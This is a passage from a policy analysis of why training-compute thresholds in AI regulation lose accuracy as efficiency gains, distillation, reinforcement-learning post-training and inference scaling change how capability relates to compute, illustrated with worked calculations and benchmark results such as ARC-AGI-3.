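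| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han | 4.1 × 10^25 | 5.1 years |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 years |
| 2.8 times (eight-month halving) | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
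| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60 times | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

After two years at the slowest rate, the capability would still take four times as much compute as the European systemic-risk threshold. At the fastest rate, it would take less than the Commission's 10^23 indicator for a general-purpose model. To keep a threshold at the same capability, legislators would have to cut it by about 60% at the slowest rate and 99.97% at the fastest. Both extremes rest on weak evidence, since the slow rate comes from tiny models and the fast one from a few short trends. But even the rates from 2.1 to 10 give compute requirements that differ 23-fold after two years.

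*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a compute threshold meant to catch dangerous models has to fall as efficiency improves, and that regulating compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train such a model. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so. It is hard to tell from the table what rate a formula would use.

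### Distillation

A developer can save compute without inventing anything if a stronger model already exists. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Ordinary pretraining shows a model only which token came next. A teacher can supply its probabilities for all the possible tokens, so the student also learns which alternatives were nearly right. A developer without access to those probabilities can train on the teacher's written answers instead.

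DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If the same proportion of compute held for a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the student would need 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of the European threshold. The proportion may not hold, because BERT was a small model with much narrower abilities than current models.

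Compute totals for distilled models usually leave out the teacher model's training, as they do under the Commission's rules, so distillation can look like a very large gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their estimate for this reason. Regulators also rely on developers' own figures, and Ansari found no independent technical check in the EU, the United States or Britain on whether a developer had used distillation to get around a threshold.

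The teacher model can belong to a competitor. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found developers using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the output of leading American models. The gap in compute spending gives them a strong reason to do so. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

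Developers with less compute have stayed close behind. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable parameters trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Distillation is probably only part of the reason. It needs a better model to learn from, so it can spread an ability quickly but does little to improve the best models.

### The frontier and what spreads beneath it

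High compute is still informative as the compute needed for a given capability falls, because the largest developers benefit from better methods too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets each developer reach a higher level with the same resources. The paper's model also includes cheaper hardware, which lets a developer afford more compute but does not change how many operations a capability takes.

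If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 27 months and 10^23 in about 80. Developers that train with those smaller amounts can then reach it. But by the time a developer with 10^25 FLOP can do so, one with 10^26 FLOP can build a model that would take 10^27 today. The developer with the most compute will therefore usually be the first to encounter any new danger.

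The largest developers are also adding compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the biggest training runs at about five times a year, or 25 times in two years. Over that period, a threshold of 10^26 meant to cover only the largest models would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27, while one meant to cover a fixed capability would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25. Those figures are 200 times apart, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long. Ansari cites a proposal to raise Europe's threshold to 10^26, which would help it keep up with the largest models but would leave more models with older capabilities below it.

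In Mertens and colleagues' data on models released between late 2022 and early 2025, the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, enough by itself to account for the whole rise in the best MMLU-Pro score. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% on that test, after adjusting for guessing, fell by a factor of 50 among major developers and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when smaller developers were included.

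Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Governments would use the delay before an ability spreads to prepare defences, perhaps with help from the stronger models. This could work for software, where a stronger model might find flaws before attackers exploit them with a weaker one. It is less promising in biology, because even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

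The delay can also be short or absent. If a developer publishes a model's parameters or has them stolen, others can use its abilities at once. Specialised models may never need much compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They warn that similar tools could help in developing biological weapons. And where a task has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, the leaders eventually stop improving and everyone else catches up.

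Even among general-purpose models, the one with the most compute is not always the best. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's research index, *AI software progress*. But GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the capability index, compared with GPT-4.5's 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI attributes the lower compute to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

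## How much capability is added after pretraining?

On mathematics and science tests, post-training has improved some models about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have, while increasing the compute used by less than a fifth. Threshold laws count operations in both stages equally. The total is a good guide to capability only if an operation adds about as much capability in either stage, or if developers all divide their compute between the stages in similar proportions.

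### How post-training changes a model

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. If the text is an exam question, the model may write an answer or another exam question, since both often come next in its training data. Developers usually correct this with supervised fine-tuning. They collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token. This adjusts the model's parameters in the same way as pretraining, but uses far less text.

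Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check a model's answers, while fine-tuning needs a person or a stronger model to write good ones. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. In each round of their standard setup, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, writing out its reasoning before every answer, and a program checked the results.

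Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right, earning 1 point for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The training program subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each attempt's score, so right attempts get +0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. The updated model makes the next round of attempts. Training strengthens whatever patterns of reasoning tend to end in right answers, without anyone showing the model how to reason.

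If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works best on problems the model solves some of the time. It also works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers easily.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers need a common unit to compare such different techniques. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the compute-equivalent gain, the same measure that researchers apply to algorithmic progress:

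Gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to pretrain a model that then receives some improvement. C′ is the compute needed to pretrain a model that performs equally well without the improvement.

For example, Google made a model called Minerva by fine-tuning its PaLM models on mathematical and scientific text. On the MATH competition problems, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat the original PaLM with 540 billion. Google had pretrained both sizes on 780 billion tokens:

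C = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (780 × 10^9) ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP

C′ > 6 × (540 × 10^9) × (780 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Gain > 67

The result is a lower bound because the small model did better than the large one. On two easier tests, even the 62-billion-parameter Minerva did slightly worse than the largest PaLM, so the gain was below 9. The compute-equivalent gain from a technique can therefore differ greatly from one test to another.

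Davidson and colleagues sorted techniques for improving a model after pretraining into five categories. Four of them (tools, prompting, scaffolding and choosing among several answers) mostly take effect when someone runs the finished model. The fifth, better fine-tuning data, changes the model itself.

| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining |
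|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | 1 to more than 20 | 0.1% |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on several tests | None |
| Scaffolding | A program that makes the model test and revise its code | More than 10 | None |
| Choosing answers | A second model picks the best of 100 attempts | More than 26 | 0.05% |
| Data | Fine-tuning on scientific papers | About 5 to more than 67 | 10% |

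Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute. Under the European Commission's test, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses a third of the original compute. Typical fine-tuning would fall far below that threshold, and even Minerva's 10% would not reach it.

The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers by the inventors of the techniques, who had reason to choose favorable tests. Many of the large models in the comparisons were trained on too little text for their size. Better-trained ones would have been harder to match, so the estimated gains are probably too high. A huge gain can also mean that more pretraining hardly helps on a particular test. If no plain language model can do a task at all, the gain can't be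 meaningfully quantified.

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning, shows how misleading the figure can be. The extra training used about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining. The gain was more than 3,900 when measured by how often people preferred its answers, which is what OpenAI had trained it for, but there was no gain on many standard language tests. The gains from separate techniques probably don't multiply, although few of the papers measured techniques both alone and together.

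### Pairs of models with the same base

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, allow a closer comparison. Developers train them with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. If a company builds one on a model it has already released, the difference in capability between the two comes from post-training and longer reasoning.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the clearest case, because the company trained it from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 using only reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps.

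OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 started from, but Epoch AI thinks it was probably GPT-4o. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports about the same pretraining loss for both models, which supports that guess. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 at its highest setting scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, the scores were 50% and 95%. The reinforcement learning used to train o1 probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

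Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converted such differences into compute-equivalent gains. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The gain on GPQA was about 9-fold. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the central estimate was 10-fold, with a range of 1 to 100.

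Part of that gain comes from running the model for longer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI compared both versions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it assumed was the same model before reasoning training. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so if the total gain were tenfold, each would account for a factor of about 3.2. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this estimate may overstate training's share. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes most of the gain to longer answers.

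The gains also vary by subject. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests in Epoch AI's collection. Reasoning models were little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken, but far better at competition mathematics. Benchmarks tend to use questions whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of question, so the average gain on benchmarks probably overstates the gain in ordinary work.

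Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* offers broader but weaker evidence of the same change. The best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Epoch loosely attributes the timing to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but the acceleration began in April 2024, about five months before o1 was released.

### The problem with adding the stages together

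When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, so it hardly mattered how much capability each post-training operation added. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff, argues that total training compute has since become a worse proxy for capability because reinforcement learning can add far more of it per operation than pretraining does.

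Denain's trend for GPQA, in which ten times the compute adds about 12 percentage points, gives an idea of the difference. Adding 10% to a model's pretraining would raise its score by:

12 × log₁₀(1.1) ≈ 0.5 points

OpenAI gained 29 points by using at most that much compute on reinforcement learning, together with longer answers. Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding 10% for reasoning training would bring the total to 6.9 × 10^24, still below Europe's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If that training improved the model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, it would do as well on these tests as a model pretrained with 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the threshold.

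Epoch AI still considers compute a useful measure, partly because auditors can check it after training. But it worries that total compute may eventually stop being useful even for choosing which models to examine.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses round numbers to illustrate the choice OpenAI faced. In its example, a company spends $200 million on pretraining a model and $2 million on post-training it. With reasoning techniques, the company could achieve the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

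OpenAI could in principle have used the new techniques on GPT-4.5 or an even larger model, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning at that scale requires a large supply of good practice tasks and many experiments, which are slower on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released it as GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold, to continue the growth of earlier GPT models.

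SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* offers a less flattering explanation: OpenAI had problems with pretraining and has since fixed them. It also says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training. Epoch AI considers it very possible that o3 started from the newer GPT-4.1. OpenAI had found cheaper ways to improve a model, but pretraining still worked. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow extended the trend from Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its extra compute predicted.

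The compute figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on all research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments. The European Commission lets developers exclude experiments that only added to staff knowledge from the compute they count, so a company can use more compute on research and still have a smaller total for legal purposes.

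Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. Raschka (2026) reported in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models kept falling through GPT-6.2 Astra. That fits the forecast but does not confirm it, because better data and methods also reduce loss.

### Whether a growing total solves the problem

A defender of thresholds can reply that the laws also count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so the total will rise as companies do more of it. Epoch AI estimated that this compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months while pretraining stays the same, it will match pretraining after eight months. Epoch AI did not expect growth that fast to last much more than a year,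 because post-training would by then make up most of the total.

Published figures for its share are scarce, and some conflict. Epoch AI put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at a fifth of its pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75%, based on 100,000 hours on H800 chips. Chips also do fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning, because much of the work is writing attempts. Epoch AI assumes that they reach 5–20% of their peak speed, compared with 15–35% in pretraining. With the H800's peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, the total comes to:

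100,000 × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.05 to 0.20 ≈ 1.8 × 10^22 to 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP

That is 0.5–2% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP estimated for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Even if the share were a fifth, the total would be 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

The software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its programming model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's marketing article *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). If another company had pretrained the base model, Cursor's training would easily exceed the Commission's one-third threshold.

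It is unclear how far the share should rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning grew from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises and then falls as the budget grows, and pretraining always gets the most compute. Neither result comes from anything near the size of a commercial model.

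Anthropic's recent models are a more direct test of the reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. The same article disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and an Anthropic employee later clarified that this included reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A commenter pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more. But most of the 2026 models did not exceed the American threshold even when post-training was counted.

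A larger total would still leave the question of what each operation had bought. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study this, and found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-curve as reinforcement learning continues:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after reinforcement learning with an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is a ceiling that the success rate cannot exceed with more of the same training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

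The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run, closely predicted the model's progress up to 100,000. But it applies to one model, one training method and one set of problems, and the ceiling depends on all three. Making the calculations in the model's final layer more precise raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

Suppose two developers' models both start at 20%, with C_mid at 10,000 chip-hours and B at 1, but the first has a ceiling of 61% and the second a ceiling of 52%. The first model solves 53% of the problems after 40,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, while the second solves only 50% after four times as much, 160,000 chip-hours. In practice the gap may be smaller, because the same change to precision made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model once Khatri and colleagues had combined it with their other improvements.

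The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the base model and on how the compute is divided, and a regulator who knew only the total compute would see neither. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) found that equal budgets produced different results depending on how developers divided them between making attempts, adjusting parameters and grading answers.

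Legislators also could not easily correct the sum by giving reinforcement learning a higher weight. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that its returns are already poor. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more computation when answering, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. Epoch AI replies that the data behind this estimate are thin. If Ord is right, a weight based on o1 would greatly exaggerate the ability of later models trained with far more reinforcement learning.

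### New ability or better access

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. If it only improves reliability, testers could find out what a model might later do by giving the pretrained version many attempts, and pretraining compute would remain a rough guide to the limit of its abilities.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.98^256). In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The further-trained versions did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the pretrained models caught up and often solved more of the problems. Reinforcement learning had made the models produce common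 solutions more often, and they seemed to have lost some rare ones.

Two other experiments from that year support the same conclusion. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du got results close to those of reinforcement learning from base models without further training, by using a slower method to select text to which the models already assigned a high probability. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues closed up to 91% of the gap between base and reasoning models by altering the base model's internal activity at selected tokens, without changing its parameters.

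Training for longer may produce a different result. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and the model found what Khatri and colleagues describe as novel solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Reinforcement learning can create ability in other settings, since DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself.

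*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests how both sides could be right. The researchers pretrained small models on 10 billion tokens of artificial problems, none of which needed more than ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning produced gains that remained when a model had 128 attempts at each problem, but only if the training problems were slightly too hard for it. Easier problems only made the model more reliable, and much harder ones gave it no successes to learn from. Commercial developers don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can't run the same test on their models.

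Making a model's existing abilities more reliable can matter as much as adding a new one when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. If reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on each of five steps from 2% to 90%, the model will finish 59% of such tasks instead of about three in a billion, even though it could already do each step sometimes.

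## How much depends on how a finished model is used?

Users can also get more out of a model without training it further, by letting it run for longer or using it with better software. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the same parameters and training compute, it scored 70.3% in the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both scores from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

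### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Writing a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction, so the 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 1.4 × 10^14 for a 1,000-token answer. Long texts take somewhat more compute per token because the model also has to refer back to earlier tokens.

A finished model can use more compute in two basic ways. In what Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call sequential inference, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning and builds on its earlier steps. In parallel inference, it makes separate attempts, and a person or program picks one. Accuracy often rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute. If ten times the compute adds five percentage points, the next five points will take a hundred times the original amount.

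Parallel attempts help most when someone can check the answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. If a program can recognise the right answer, ten attempts will find it with a probability of 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If nobody can check and the user takes the most common answer, more attempts make the user more likely to end up with the wrong one.

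### Trading training for inference

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can usually replace about 100 times more training compute. Performance then tends to level off, except in mathematics and coding, where much larger increases in inference compute still help.

Toby Ord gives a similar rate for smaller increases in his Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the trade-off against newer models, including reasoning models, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*.

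| Tasks | Increase in inference | Training compute it replaces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| Mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| One mathematics test | 10 times the attempts | 5 times | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| Tasks in general | 10 times | 3 to 10 times | Forethought |
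| GPQA Diamond | 14 times the tokens | 10 times | Ruiloba Portilla |

The first four rows are not fully independent, because they draw largely on one analysis that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson published in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique saves about a factor of ten. On most tasks, a hundredfold saving would therefore take more than one technique, and the gains may overlap. Current models also reason at length by default, so an ordinary answer may already include part of the increase.

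The GPQA figure comes from comparing the best models at two levels of training compute. Those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, but the token counts give about 1.2. Each token takes more computation on a larger model. If the 10^25 models had about three times as many parameters, the smaller ones used only about 4.5 times as many operations to reach the same score. On this test at least, a relatively small increase in inference compute made up for a tenfold difference in training compute.

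### What one hard problem costs

Suppose the owner of the 70-billion-parameter model wants it to perform like a model trained with 100 times the compute. At the expensive end of the estimate for most tasks, this takes 1,000 times the usual inference, which could mean 1,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each:

1,000 × 1,000 × (1.4 × 10^11) = 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP

Training the better model would take 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 4.5 billion times as much. It would therefore take fewer operations overall only if the owner had more than roughly 4.5 billion problems to solve. A service that answers 100 million questions a day would reach that number in 45 days. A group trying to break into one computer network would never need to solve nearly that many.

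Prices show the same difference. The software developer Simon Willison gives GPT-6 Astra's price as $50 per million output tokens, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens costs 5 cents and 1,000 attempts cost $50. Increases of 100,000 to a million times, which still help in mathematics and coding, would cost $5,000 to $50,000 per problem. No company would spend that on a routine customer question, but a government might well spend it to find a serious flaw in widely used software. Heavy inference is affordable when one success is worth a lot, which matters for the state laws because they define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident.

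These costs are falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model that reached each of several scores on a broad index of benchmarks, and found that the cost of running the index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The weighted average, excluding one outlying trend, was a factor of 27. Even at the slower rate, a problem that cost $50,000 to solve would cost less than $2,000 a year later. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total compute capacity.

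The need for inference can also slow the spread of an ability, because someone who downloads or steals a model's parameters can use the ability only as often as they can pay to run the model. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* predicts that a rapid increase in inference during deployment would make openly released models somewhat less important for this reason.

### The same model in different setups

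ARC-AGI-3 shows how much scaffolding can matter. A model has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing it, and it scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with people. In the standard setup, it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The setup adapted to OpenAI's models also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises older material when the record gets too long.

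ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor in both setups. The testers also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
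| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the adapted setup, which kept its memory intact, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, far above its best score in the standard setup. More reasoning helped a great deal in the standard setup but hardly at all in the adapted one. The cheapest run in each setup used the most reasoning effort, probably because working out how a game works leads to fewer wasted moves. Ranking the runs by spending would therefore have put them badly out of order.

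They were still expensive compared with people. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported 55 games in the test set, so the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

An earlier OpenAI model shows a similar effect. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official setup. That setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

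OpenAI stood to benefit from the higher score, but it also uses both settings in its own products, so that score is probably closer to what customers get. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. The standard setup is better for comparing models, but a regulator who wants to know what people can do with one of them needs a result obtained with the settings its products use.

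Mixing scores from the standard and adapted setups can make progress look faster than it was. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points in under two months. The first score comes from the standard setup, and the second matches the adapted one. In the standard setup, the rise was about 55 points, so the change of software accounts for the other 37.

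An even larger gap comes from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% using Strands' software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is weaker evidence, because Strands was advertising its product and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

These games probably exaggerate the usual effect of scaffolding. Each one takes many moves, so a model that forgets its reasoning between moves is badly handicapped, but that kind of memory is irrelevant to a test made up of separate questions. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most work.

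Ruiloba Portilla varied the amount of reasoning instead of the software, testing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. Both usually improved as they used more tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools while helping a customer, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. The larger model still scored higher at every token budget.

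On the harder tests, the model with more training compute also made better use of extra inference, so a developer who wants the best results needs both and can't simply replace training with inference.

### Where the gains stop

Using more tokens improves a model's results only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by half-year of release and found diminishing gains from extra tokens in every group. In most groups, the model that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. Newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores peaked, but the gain per token did not consistently rise. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise says the trade-off works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

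Imperfect checking is one thing that limits how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Over a million attempts, the checker will accept about 100 right answers and 10,000 wrong ones. Fewer than 1% of the accepted answers are right, and ten million attempts would not improve that proportion.

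Programs can check some answers almost perfectly, such as a formal proof or code that has to pass a set of tests. Other answers are slow to check or impossible to check automatically. A proposed laboratory method may need weeks of experiments, and nobody can test a ten-year business plan many times. Repeated attempts are also practical only when failures have minor consequences; an intruder who sets off an alarm on the first attempt, for example, may not be able to try again.

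It is less clear whether better models will depend less on scaffolding. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about eight points higher in the standard setup than its predecessor's best, and the gap between its scores in the two setups was 30 points, down from 37. But both models had nearly reached the maximum in the adapted setup, so a higher standard score would almost inevitably narrow the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol was much weaker than either and gained only 25 points from the adapted setup, although it was tested on different games.

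Stronger models may need less scaffolding from people because they can write their own. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. Nobody had to design those programs in advance, but someone still had to give the model a place to run them. A company can still limit what the model does by withholding that access.

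### What counting inference would involve

A model's training compute is fixed before customers use it, so it can't reflect any of these choices. GPT-6.2 Astra's training compute is the same whether it scores 70% or 100%. Training compute is still informative about models that people use in similar ways, since Ruiloba Portilla found that groups of models trained with more of it scored higher at every inference budget.

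Epoch AI gives an example of how inference can increase output without increasing training compute. A company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and uses another 10^26 to run copies of it. It can double its output by running twice as many copies, or by training a better model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and keeping inference the same. Both options use a total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but only the second would exceed the American threshold. The extra copies can work on more tasks at once, though they won't necessarily solve a problem that one copy can't.

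*The Inference Gap* warns that developers could combine training runs below the threshold with heavy inference to match the leading models' abilities. It adds that safety tests at one inference budget can miss what a model does with a larger one.

Legislators could not fix this by adding the compute used for answers to the training total. An answer that takes 10^15 FLOP adds a billionth to a training total of 10^24, and counting everyone's answers would mostly measure the model's popularity. If the 70-billion-parameter model answered 100 million questions a day at 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP each, its combined total for training and answers would pass Europe's systemic-risk threshold after about 264 days without any change in what it could do.

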